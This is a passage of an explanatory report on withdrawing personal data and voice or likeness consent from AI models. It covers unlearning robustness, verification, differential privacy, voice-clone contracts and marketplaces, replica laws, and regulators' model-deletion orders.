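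A few months later, *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning for language models, concluded that methods based on gradient ascent mostly suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), suppressed knowledge returns easily because existing methods mainly change the few strongest patterns in a model's internal numbers, which further training quickly restores. The paper's own method targets weaker patterns, where changes last longer, and resists recovery much better.

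A holder might undo unlearning by accident. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models made to unlearn biological research papers regained some of that knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that, in models whose internal representations had changed, a few examples related to the missing subject restored it fully, but unrelated examples did not. The results may differ because the papers tested different methods, or because the harmless text in *BLUR* was not entirely unrelated to what had been removed. In either case, a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on medical notes is using related text.

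Some unlearned models appear to resist relearning only because they no longer work properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a modest budget. Accuracy on questions about the removed biology and hacking knowledge rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for an adaptive version of it. Some other versions regained very little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. Reporting only the recovery figure could therefore make a broken model look like a success.

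This evidence may not fully apply to removing one person, because a model can partly rebuild its knowledge of biology from neighbouring subjects, but nothing else in its training would help it rebuild Renata's phone number. The TOFU test, which uses invented authors, is closer to her case. On that test, *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 out of 1 at removing 1% of the material from a model with 3 billion parameters, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.828. The removal still became less effective when the researchers trained the model on the removed material again.

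One way to test whether a model has unlearned someone's data is to train it on that data again and measure how quickly it relearns. This is an odd test of privacy, since anyone who can run it already has the data. Comparing the unlearned model with one that never had the data makes the test more informative. If the unlearned model relearns faster, some trace of the data probably remained. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison with Llama 2 on the TOFU benchmark. Models unlearned with its method relearned the material more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent and other common methods, but they did not match full retraining.

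The defenders' best reply comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which tests whether a model recovers removed facts without being shown them again. After a method called JensUn had removed five topics, the researchers retrained the model on two of them and asked 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 (15%) after 1,000. In one of the paper's tests, an earlier method built to resist relearning went back up to 58%. JensUn's result is much better than that of any model in the table above that could still hold a conversation, but it comes from a different test, and the model still answered some questions correctly.

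### Whether it comes back after compression

Many people quantize a model to compress it before they run it, and researchers noticed a few years ago that this alone could undo unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that rounding is the cause. Quantization sorts weights into buckets and gives every weight in a bucket the same value. If unlearning moves a weight by much less than the width of a bucket, the old and new values usually land in the same bucket, and quantization erases the difference.

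*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that gradient-based unlearning changes each weight in Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.000001, while a common 4-bit compression format rounds weights into buckets about 0.00084 wide. On these figures, only about one weight in 840 would change bucket. With every gradient-based method the paper tested, some of the removed knowledge came back after compression, and scores rose by 0.06 to 0.07. This failure is partial, and much smaller than the recovery further training can cause.

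Its proposed fix concentrates the same total change in fewer weights. If a fraction *f* of the weights receives all of it, each can move 1/√*f* times as far. Changing one weight in a thousand lets each changed weight move about 32 times as far, which is still not far enough to cross a bucket. The method therefore also sets a minimum size for each change.

Other papers report similar progress. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also needed to change only about 0.1% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to help its unlearning survive 4-bit compression. JensUn's model answered none of the questions about the removed material after 8-bit or 4-bit compression. The unlearning in *KUDA* (2026) also survived both, though the 4-bit model became somewhat less useful. Results vary with the material. In *Fast Unlearning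 at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression raised the score for remembered facts from news articles by 9.43 points, to 28.80, but lowered the score for books by 5.42 points, to 25.48.

A developer can now choose a method that mostly survives compression, but resistance to further training is less settled.

### How an outsider could check

Suppose the company tells Renata that it has removed her recordings from a large speech model. She can ask the model to imitate her, but the company controls the replies and could use a filter to block the imitation without making the model unlearn anything.

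To check whether removal worked, researchers often use membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's responses whether a record was in its training data. If the test can no longer pick out the record, the record's influence may be gone, or the test may be too weak. *SMI* (2026) calls the second possibility "illusory forgetting". Brännvall and colleagues point out that if a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, a leak affecting only a few people per thousand may not stand out from the false alarms.

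A dishonest company could also fake its model's responses to pass the test. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked responses from image classifiers that still had all their original internal knowledge. The faked responses passed output-based checks about 97% of the time, whether the request was to remove a whole class of images or individual pictures.

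They then built a checker that compares the numbers inside the model before and after the supposed unlearning. It correctly classified genuine and failed unlearning in 98.9% of class requests and 94.9% of individual ones, and rejected more than 99% of the fakes. But the checker needs to run both the old and new models in an environment that reports their internal numbers accurately. A company that wanted to cheat might supply the wrong old model or tamper with that environment. They did not test the checker on language or speech models.

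A deeper difficulty is that different datasets can produce the same model, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains. Similarly, 4 and 6 average 5, and so do 3 and 7, so someone who sees only the 5 can't tell which numbers went into it. In principle, a company could leave its weights untouched and argue that training without Renata's data might have produced them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an outsider can audit only the procedure, by checking that the company ran an algorithm designed for inspection.

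Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit tests the unlearning procedure. The auditor repeatedly trains a model and unlearns part of its data, randomly choosing each time which batches of data to include in training. The auditor then tries to guess from the finished model which batches were included. The success rate of these guesses gives a lower limit on ε, which measures how far unlearning falls short of retraining. The limit was very small for certified methods, but it often exceeded 50 or 60 for common methods without a proof, including gradient ascent. At ε = 50, one outcome could be *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 billion trillion, times more likely than it should be, so the formal guarantee would be worthless.

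This is a strong way to expose a bad method, but the auditors used small models trained on pictures and Shakespeare. Hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training of a leading language model many times. Even a perfect result would show only that the method works. Renata would still need evidence that the company had used it on her recordings, and for that she would probably have to rely on an inspector with access to the company's training records.

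### The old copy and the new one

Unlearning produces a new model file, and anyone who has the old file keeps the person's contribution unless they choose to replace it. This hardly matters for a hosted model if the company deletes its old weights and backups, but with an open-weight model, even perfect unlearning withdraws the contribution only from versions released afterwards.

Publishing the new file can also make the old one more revealing, because anyone who has both can compare them for clues to what the developer removed. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this after full retraining, which nearly everyone treats as the safest kind of unlearning. They fine-tuned two language models on news and books from MUSE, then made new versions without 10% of that data. They counted how often they could recover the exact second half of a removed passage from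 its first half.

| What the researchers had | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

The new model alone leaked almost nothing, as exact unlearning is meant to guarantee, but that guarantee does not hold against someone who also has the old model. For Phi-1.5, having both models more than doubled the number of passages recovered. The gain was smaller for Llama 2, which had memorised more to begin with. Wu and colleagues also found that the gain shrank as they trained the old model for longer, so comparing the two models helps most when the old one has memorised the data only moderately well.

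The researchers made the strong assumption that the attacker already knew half of each passage. But someone who looks up a patient may well have the name and date of birth from the top of a medical record, and Wu and colleagues also recovered more from simulated patient records when they used both models. Instead of the old weights, an attacker can sometimes use detailed outputs saved from a hosted model before the change. *CRFU* (2025) describes earlier attacks that used the difference between a model's outputs before and after unlearning to reveal the deleted data.

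Combining many people's requests into one new version may do little to hide each person's request, since the amount of data removed made little difference in Wu and colleagues' tests. A developer might make the old and new versions harder to compare by adding a lot of new training data at the same time, but Wu and colleagues did not test that.

This leaves someone like Renata with an awkward choice once a model trained on her recordings is public. If she asks for removal, future versions won't use them, but anyone who has the old version can compare it with a new one to try to work out what was removed. If she doesn't ask, every future version will go on using her recordings. Removal is probably still better when most people will use the new version and few would bother to attack the old one, but it would be worse if she mainly fears one determined person.

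### Limiting each person's influence before release

Differential privacy avoids the problem of old copies by limiting what a model can learn from any one record in the first place. The protection is in the weights from the start, so every copy has it. A training method is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set *T* of possible results:

Pr[training with the record gives a result in *T*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[training without it gives a result in *T*] + δ

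The definition in *Private Uniform Language Generation* (2026), put in terms of training, resembles that of approximate unlearning, but it applies before anyone has asked for removal. Developers usually meet it by limiting how much each example can change the weights at each step, then adding random noise.

The number ε limits how much anyone can learn about whether a record was used. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a recording of Renata was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 1. If δ is small enough to ignore, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most *e*^ε. At ε = 1 they become at most 2.72 to 1, and the probability is:

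2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1) = 0.73

So the person can become at most 73% sure, however clever the attack. At ε = 2 the limit is 88%, and at ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit at all. (Real attacks often do much worse than the limit allows.)

The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, so it also covers someone who compares two versions. If a company trained the first version with differential privacy and then retrained without Renata's recording, the second version would contain nothing about the recording, and the limit on the first would still apply. This is an advantage over unlearning, but as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, it is not the same as removal, because her recording still has a small effect on the model. Reducing that effect to exactly zero would require ε = 0 for everyone's data, and then the model could learn nothing.

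The protection that differential privacy gives depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained entirely with differential privacy and released openly. Its limit of ε = 2 applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that repeated sequences count separately and that some documents could appear up to seven times. For seven copies, the limits add up to ε = 14, which allows odds of more than a million to one.

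A person with many records has the same problem. If a company cut Renata's twenty hours of speech into ten-second clips, she would have 7,200 records, and a limit for each clip would give her almost no protection as a person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), which deals with summaries of users' records, combines each user's records and caps the total. This limits the whole person's contribution, but the developer has to know which records belong to whom, which is easy for a company with named voice actors and very hard for one that collects text from the web.

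The protection also reduces accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11.24% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, answered 39.75%. VaultGemma's developers compare its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. However, they found memorised training text in every ordinary Gemma model they compared and detected none in VaultGemma.

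Fine-tuning with differential privacy similarly reduces performance. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.795 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy at ε = 3 it scored 0.462, and loosening the limit to ε = 8 raised the score only to 0.483. Guessing randomly among the three possible answers would score about 0.33.

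Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained with differential privacy also make up more facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that included recent AI topics, then checked the claims in the articles it wrote about those topics. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned nothing useful about the topics. The differences were smaller for science articles, whose subjects were probably in GPT-J's original training data.

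A developer might accept these drawbacks for a model that learns from millions of people and doesn't depend on any one of them. Differential privacy can't protect Renata in the same way from the adapter that imitates her. The adapter is useful only because it has learned a great deal from her recordings, and a strict limit on her influence would stop it from sounding like her.

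## Taking back permission to use a voice or a face

How Renata can get rid of an adapter that imitates her, and perhaps the audio people have made with it, depends on whether she agreed to the replica. If she did, her contract may let her withdraw or prevent her from doing so. If a stranger cloned her voice from an audiobook, she has no contract to end, so she needs a law or a website's rules that she can use against that person.

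### Contracts that actors regret

Companies that sell AI avatars film an actor for half a day in front of a green screen. Their customers then choose a face and type what it should say. The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes several actors who regretted such a deal. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found his avatar recommending ice baths for acne and lemon balm tea for weight loss on TikTok and Instagram, sometimes presented as a surgeon or a gynaecologist. He told AFP that his contract prevented him from getting the videos removed.

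Adam Coy, an actor in New York, sold a company called MCM a year's use of his face and voice for $1,000. A few months later, his partner's mother found videos of his avatar claiming to come from the future and announcing disasters. His contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. The British actor Connor Yeates signed a three-year contract with Synthesia, a large avatar company, for €4,600, and later found his avatar promoting the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Synthesia said its moderators had missed a few videos because of a gap in its rules, which it has since closed.

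Coy and Yeates agreed to licences with end dates. A one-year licence works like a withdrawal that both sides agree to in advance, although videos from that year may stay online. Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer, told AFP that many contracts instead allow worldwide, unlimited and irrevocable use.

Some American states refuse to enforce the vaguest of these contracts. Under a California law in force since January 2025, a replica clause is unenforceable if it lets a company use the replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. New York has a similar law. Both laws help someone who signed a vague contract alone, but a precise, permanent licence could still be valid.

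An actor may also have signed before anyone could foresee the replica. Gayanne Potter recorded her voice in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish speech technology company, under standard terms that gave it the rights to the recordings. She understood that they were for e-learning and visually impaired people. Brady reports in *'AI stole my voice'* that Potter had spent two years trying to get the replica made from them off the internet when ScotRail, Scotland's national train operator, began using it for announcements in 2025. ReadSpeaker answered that it had a contract and had already addressed her concerns. ScotRail told her to take the matter up with ReadSpeaker.

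Potter's lawyers had complained to the UK's data protection regulator that February. The regulator replied that it had no jurisdiction, because ReadSpeaker was in Sweden and had no customers using the voice in the UK. The second reason no longer holds since ScotRail's purchase. The GDPR applies to a company in Sweden, so Potter might do better with the Swedish regulator, though ReadSpeaker could still argue that it relies on the contract and not on her consent.

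Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, agreed to even less. The French law firm DDG recounts that anonymous clients paid them $1,200 and $400 for recordings and assured them they were for internal research. The clients worked for Lovo, an AI speech company, which sold clones of the two voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

The actors, Lehrman and Sage, sued Lovo, and in July 2025 a federal judge held that copyright does not protect the attributes of a voice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025). They could still pursue other claims, but Lovo went bankrupt and the judge halted the case in June 2026. Ahmed (2026) points out in *The Deepfake Watchlist* that a company can shut down before a case against it reaches a verdict. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells tools for marking and detecting AI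 audio, and so has a commercial reason to stress how badly lawsuits work.

### Suspending consent during a strike

A union can negotiate terms that an actor short of money cannot. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, negotiated 2025 contracts for commercials that require producers to give performers 48 hours' notice before work that involves creating or using a digital replica. The notice can be shorter for last-minute jobs (DLA Piper, 2025).

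SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement goes further and lets performers withdraw consent temporarily. Members ratified it in July 2025, after a strike in which AI was the main obstacle to a deal. According to the union's summary, quoted in PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement*, performers can suspend consent "for the generation of new AI material during a strike". GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* had earlier described the right more broadly, as covering replica "use".

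If the later wording is exact, the withdrawal applies only to future generation. A studio may keep selling a game that already contains generated lines, but can't generate more until the strike ends. That is enough to serve the clause's main purpose of stopping studios from replacing strikers with replicas of them. The withdrawal should also be easier to enforce than most, because the union knows which studios signed and those studios will need its members for their next game.

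### Notice periods on voice marketplaces

ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech, runs a marketplace where people can share a clone of their voice and earn money when others use it. The clones stay on ElevenLabs' servers, so the company can switch any of them off. In *Introducing Voice Actor Payouts*, it tells owners that they keep "full control" of their voice, but they give up some of that control if they choose a notice period.

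Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (6 March 2026), new users can no longer add a voice once its owner withdraws it. Anyone who had already added it can keep generating speech until the notice period ends, and may keep using the results afterwards. If the owner set no notice period, everyone loses access to the voice immediately. Owners can lengthen the period later but not shorten it. The terms give 30 days as an example, but ElevenLabs' *What is a notice period?* puts the minimum at three months and the maximum at two years.

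A longer notice period earns the voice's owner more. Suppose Renata accepts a two-year period for the higher rate, and in January 2027 hears her voice in an advertisement she hates. She can withdraw that day, but existing users may continue until January 2029. If she turns on automatic checks for prohibited text, they will apply only to people who add her voice after that. The *Voice Library Addendum* from ACE Studio, a music company, uses nearly the same wording about notice periods and finished recordings.

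The delay gives a publisher halfway through a series of audiobooks time to finish it or find another narrator. Without the delay, the publisher would avoid the marketplace because voices could disappear suddenly. But the delay also protects a customer whose conduct made the owner want to leave. ElevenLabs can act faster, because the terms allow it to remove any shared voice at any time without notice.

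The terms also require owners to consent to the processing of their voice data, and they preserve people's rights under data protection law. An owner in the EU could therefore argue that Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets them withdraw that consent immediately, whatever notice period they chose. ElevenLabs might reply that it needs the data to perform its contract. The owner's argument would be strongest if they had never understood that the notice period could not be shortened.

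A notice period makes much less sense when the person never agreed. In November 2024 the Danish Rights Alliance (2024), which acts for artists and other rights holders, announced that it had removed a clone of David Bateson's voice from ElevenLabs. Bateson voices the main character in the *Hitman* games, and 7,500 users had used the clone. The Alliance found that such clones could stay in users' private libraries for up to two years after ElevenLabs removed them from its public library.

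Two years is also the longest notice period an owner can choose, so the delay probably occurred because the system treated whoever uploaded the clone as its owner. The Alliance says it got Bateson's clone removed from the private libraries too, which would have been impossible with 7,500 downloaded adapters.

### Lending a face to a video app

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, let users record a short clip of themselves and then decide who could put them in generated videos. OpenAI told users that they could at any time revoke access or remove any video that included them. Revoking access stopped other people from making new videos, but users had to remove existing ones separately. To help, the app showed them every video that used their likeness, including other users' unpublished drafts.

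This form of withdrawal was unusually strong for a consumer product, since it let the person erase existing videos inside the app as well as block new ones. It had no effect on a video that someone had saved and posted on TikTok. The person had to use TikTok's complaint process for that copy, just as someone who had never consented would.

### Voices cloned without permission

In January 2026, eight French voice actors sent formal demands to two American platforms, VoiceDub and Fish Audio, that offered clones of their voices. They wanted the clones removed and €20,000 each. Seventeen more joined them, and the group of 25 includes the French voices of Julia Roberts, Richard Gere and Angelina Jolie. According to del Amo (2026), in *El doblaje español planea actuar frente a la clonación con IA* ("Spanish dubbing plans to act against AI cloning"), VoiceDub removed its clones in February, and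 Fish Audio agreed in the spring to remove 47 models. (OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* attributes the 47 to both platforms together.)

The actors got this far by sending letters, so they have no court judgment that others could rely on. They still want the money, a total of €500,000 for all 25. Their lawyer, Jonathan Elkaim, hopes for a precedent and wants the platforms barred from France if they refuse to follow French and European law. The actors argue that French law protects a voice as part of a person's identity, that a voice is biometric data which nobody may process without explicit consent, and that the platforms compete unfairly by exploiting actors' reputations. They also say that licensing a performance for one film does not license it for training AI.

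Other French performers have had some success. The publisher of a *Tomb Raider* collection stopped using a clone of Françoise Cadol's voice after a formal demand; Cadol is the French voice of Lara Croft (Mouron, 2026, *Du doublage au clonage de voix par intelligence artificielle*). In July 2026, the actor Denis Podalydès won a first court victory over an anonymous YouTuber who had used AI to read texts in Podalydès's voice (Krug, 2026, *Denis Podalydès*).

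Sources in the Spanish dubbing industry told del Amo that dozens of actors had been cloned. They said platforms usually delete a clone when someone complains, but it soon reappears. An actor who gets one clone removed may have to keep searching for new copies, which uploaders can post under any name.

Phil Sayer, who told London Underground passengers to "mind the gap", died in 2016. Early in 2026 his widow, Elinor Hamilton, learned that someone had uploaded a clone of his voice to Fish Audio. Ahmed reports that the uploader only had to tick a box, but Fish Audio asked Hamilton for her husband's death certificate before it would remove the clone. She did not want to give the certificate to strangers. In late June the clone was still available, and people had used it more than a thousand times.

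In *I Think I’m A Clone Now*, Hamilton explains that the family made their own clone of her husband with ElevenLabs, for railway announcements. They gave the company his death certificate and proof that she was next of kin, and it keeps the clone in a folder that only the family can open. They wanted "total control" over how anyone used it. That control covers only their own clone, and it did not stop a stranger from making another from recordings that millions of passengers have heard.

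Fish Audio (2026) asks anyone who wants a voice removed to provide photo identification and documents that connect them to the voice, such as film credits. It will not act on a complaint that a voice merely "sounds like me". A representative needs a letter signed by the voice actor, which the actor's widow cannot get. In July the company added a faster route that verifies the complainant's voice, but this also seems to assume that the actor is alive. The company's guide includes no deadline for a decision and no commitment to block the same voice if someone uploads it again.

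The actor Cate Blanchett's nonprofit, RSL Media, lets people record a refusal in advance. Its free registry, launched in June 2026, produces an identifier that AI companies can check before they train on someone's face or voice, though they are not obliged to. A dated refusal could still be useful evidence, especially against a company that claims it assumed the person had agreed.

### What each law can remove

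Laws on replicas may cover the output (a picture or recording), the tool that makes it, or the model file, but many cover only the output.

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, sites that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Consent to the making of an image does not count as consent to its publication, so someone who posed for a partner can still object when the partner posts the picture. But the act does not cover voices or ordinary pictures. Nor does it cover the tools used to make the images, so a site could remove every fake of a woman and still host the adapter that produced them.

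The NO FAKES Act, a bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on 18 June 2026, would give everyone in the US a right over replicas of their voice and appearance. The version introduced in April 2025 also covers products and services designed mainly to imitate specific people without permission. An adapter for one named actress comes close to that description. That version would also limit a living adult's licence to ten years, so an actor could no longer permanently sign away the rights to their voice. The sponsors have promised further changes, so these provisions may not survive.

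Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue over unauthorised use of their voice or likeness. It also covers anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. A general image model probably falls outside this second provision because it has many other purposes.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding protection against realistic imitations to copyright law from March 2026. People could demand the removal of a published imitation of their face or voice, and their heirs could do so for 50 years after their death. Such a rule would be useful to Elinor Hamilton, because the UK has no general right in one's own voice, as CMS's *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026) explains. Claimants there have to rely on laws about copyright, data protection or misleading trade, and the last mainly helps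 the very famous.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban is in the AI Act and came from a different amendment than the one on personal data that is still under negotiation. It applies to the tool, so a regulator can act against an app without first finding a victim. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices, so giving an app away free is no defence. An adapter on its own may not count as an "AI system", since it does nothing without a base model.

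| Law | What it covers | Deadline for removal | Penalties | Re-uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Intimate images | 48 hours after a valid request | Up to 2 years in prison for publishing an image of an adult, 3 for a child; civil penalties for sites | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| NO FAKES bill (US) | Replicas, and tools designed mainly to imitate specific people | As soon as technically and practically feasible | Up to $750,000 per work for sites that knowingly host replicas | Sites would have to keep out matching copies |
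| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Unauthorised uses, and tools made primarily for them | None; a court can order removal | Damages; also a misdemeanour | No general duty to block |
| Danish proposal of 2025 | Published realistic imitations | No fixed number of hours | Compensation | No general duty to block |
| EU ban on nudification apps | The AI system | None; supplying it is already illegal | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | No rule on individual images |

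Blocking identical copies does little to stop a replica. A site can fingerprint a removed picture and block it from being uploaded again, but anyone with the adapter can make a new picture in seconds. Blocking the adapter by its own fingerprint has the same weakness, because a few more training steps produce a different file that generates the same face.

A court can forbid future use more broadly. In a French case that did not involve AI, a man's voice from an interview was used in a song. DDG reports that an appeal court ordered the producers to remove his voice from all future uses of the recording and the video, with a penalty of €500 a day starting after four months. The order did not affect copies that people had already bought. It worked because the man knew whom to sue and a record company can afford to remix a song.

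### Civitai's ban and where the adapters went

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face made to imitate identifiable people. Many intimate fakes are made with such models, most of which are adapters. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women, from film stars to people with small followings on Instagram. Making a model took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

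In May 2025 Civitai, the site that had earlier banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because of that model's licence, banned models and images of real people. It acted under pressure from payment companies. They had more influence over the site than most of the women in the pictures because they could threaten its whole income, whereas a victim can only complain about one file at a time.

Many of the files soon reappeared. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, roughly one for every seven in the Oxford count, although the two collections may only partly overlap. If each person holding a copy had a 0.1% chance of sharing it, as assumed earlier for other models, about 35% of adapters with 430 downloads would reappear, which is more than the reported uploads suggest.

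But a few famous faces probably accounted for many of the downloads. An adapter of a little-known woman might have had 20 downloads, which on the same assumption would give it only a 2% chance of reappearing. Civitai's ban may have helped her much more than a film star. She still can't know whether one of those 20 people was someone she knows who had a reason to want the file and kept it.

### Parody, false complaints and proof

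The most common objection to replica laws is that they will remove lawful speech along with the fakes. Three Republican senators raised it when the committee approved NO FAKES, Ahmed reports, and Ted Cruz gave the example of satirical campaign advertisements with AI images of sitting officials. The bill has exceptions for news, commentary and parody, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has warned that such speech could still be removed. A filter that only matches files could block a television report about a fake speech by a senator, because the report contains the same clip as the fake.

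Courts can make that distinction, though slowly. In August 2025 a Berlin court considered a YouTube video that used an AI voice strikingly similar to an actor's. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker* (2025), the court held that freedom of art and expression did not justify the use, because it was commercial. A campaigner who makes no money from a parody would have a better case under that reasoning than the YouTuber did.

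The Take It Down Act leaves less room for such judgement. A site has 48 hours to decide, faces penalties if it wrongly keeps an image, and has legal protection if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The safe choice is therefore to remove everything reported, and the act does not require sites to offer a counter-notice like the one in copyright law. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The short deadline is easier to defend because the act covers only intimate images, which people rarely have a good reason to publish without consent, and because a fake can reach a victim's whole school within a day. It would be much harder to justify for an ordinary imitation of a politician's voice.

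It can also be unclear who owns a voice. Two people can sound alike without either having copied the other, and many voice actors work in voices unlike their own. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of Nancy Cartwright, who voices Bart Simpson. Imitating Bart arguably harms the owners of the character more than it infringes Cartwright's identity. If Cartwright asked a site to remove a clone of Bart's voice and the studio wanted to keep it up, the site would have to decide who owned the voice.

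Fish Audio's demand for documents is a reasonable protection against false complaints, including those from people who want to silence a competitor. But it requires the person asking for removal to supply all the proof. ElevenLabs asked Hamilton for the same kind of evidence before it cloned her husband's voice, when she wanted the clone and had every reason to supply it. If Fish Audio had asked the uploader for Phil Sayer's death certificate and proof of kinship, the clone would probably not have been made.

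## Orders to recall or delete a model

Phil Sayer's widow had to ask a website to remove his voice, and the website could refuse. A public authority or a court can order a company to delete a model and punish it if it disobeys. But an order binds only the parties it names. If a developer has published a model's weights, the authority can usually reach the developer, but most of the copies belong to people the authority doesn't know about.

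### Models built on wrongly obtained data in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Since 2019 it has sometimes made companies delete both wrongly obtained data and the models they trained on it. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The reason, according to Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, is that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they developed with it (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024).

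The best-known case concerns Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's news service, the company used customers' photos to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses under the name Ever AI and later Paravision. The FTC accused it of deceiving users about this and of keeping their photos after they deactivated their accounts.

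In its 2021 order, the FTC used the term "Affected Work Product" for the models Everalbum had to destroy. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* quotes the definition, which covers anything developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. It sets no minimum share. If Everalbum had trained a model on a million licensed photos and one photo from its Ever app, it would have had to destroy the model. This makes the order simple to apply, because the company's training records are enough to show whether a model is covered, and nobody has to measure how much the photos influenced the weights. The definition also seems to rule out unlearning as an alternative to deletion, since a model that has unlearned a photo was still developed partly with it.

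Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the models and send the FTC a sworn statement confirming it. The order also imposed reporting duties for twenty years. A sworn statement gives the people who sign it a strong reason to check for backups, though it doesn't prove that none were kept. Paravision said at the time that it had already released a newer model trained without Ever's photos, so the order probably set it back less than it would have a year earlier.

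The order did not name the businesses that had bought the technology. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which campaigns for free enterprise, asked whether the duty to delete extended to models derived from the originals. The order's phrase "in part" arguably covers a later model that Everalbum itself built from an earlier one, but it would not oblige a customer to delete its own adapted copy.

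In December 2023 the FTC partly addressed this problem in a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the models developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. This resembles Article 19 of the GDPR in that the company must notify recipients it knows, so it would do little about a file that thousands of strangers had downloaded.

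Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces orders to delete algorithms to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. The company had already gone bankrupt, so the case showed little about how a working business would comply. None of the companies in these cases had published its model weights.

The FTC now seems reluctant to order deletion. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", although "all options are definitely on the table" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014 OkCupid had broken its privacy policy by giving about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition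 company. The settlement forbids OkCupid to misrepresent what it does with data, but does not require anyone to pay or delete anything. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

Clarifai deleted the OkCupid photos even though the settlement did not require it to. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had never shared the data. This came twelve years late for the people in the photos, who have only the company's word that the models are gone.

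### What European data protection regulators can order

European regulators have to consider the cost before they order a company to delete a model. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, a national authority can act without waiting for a complaint when a developer has unlawfully trained a model on personal data. It can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both.

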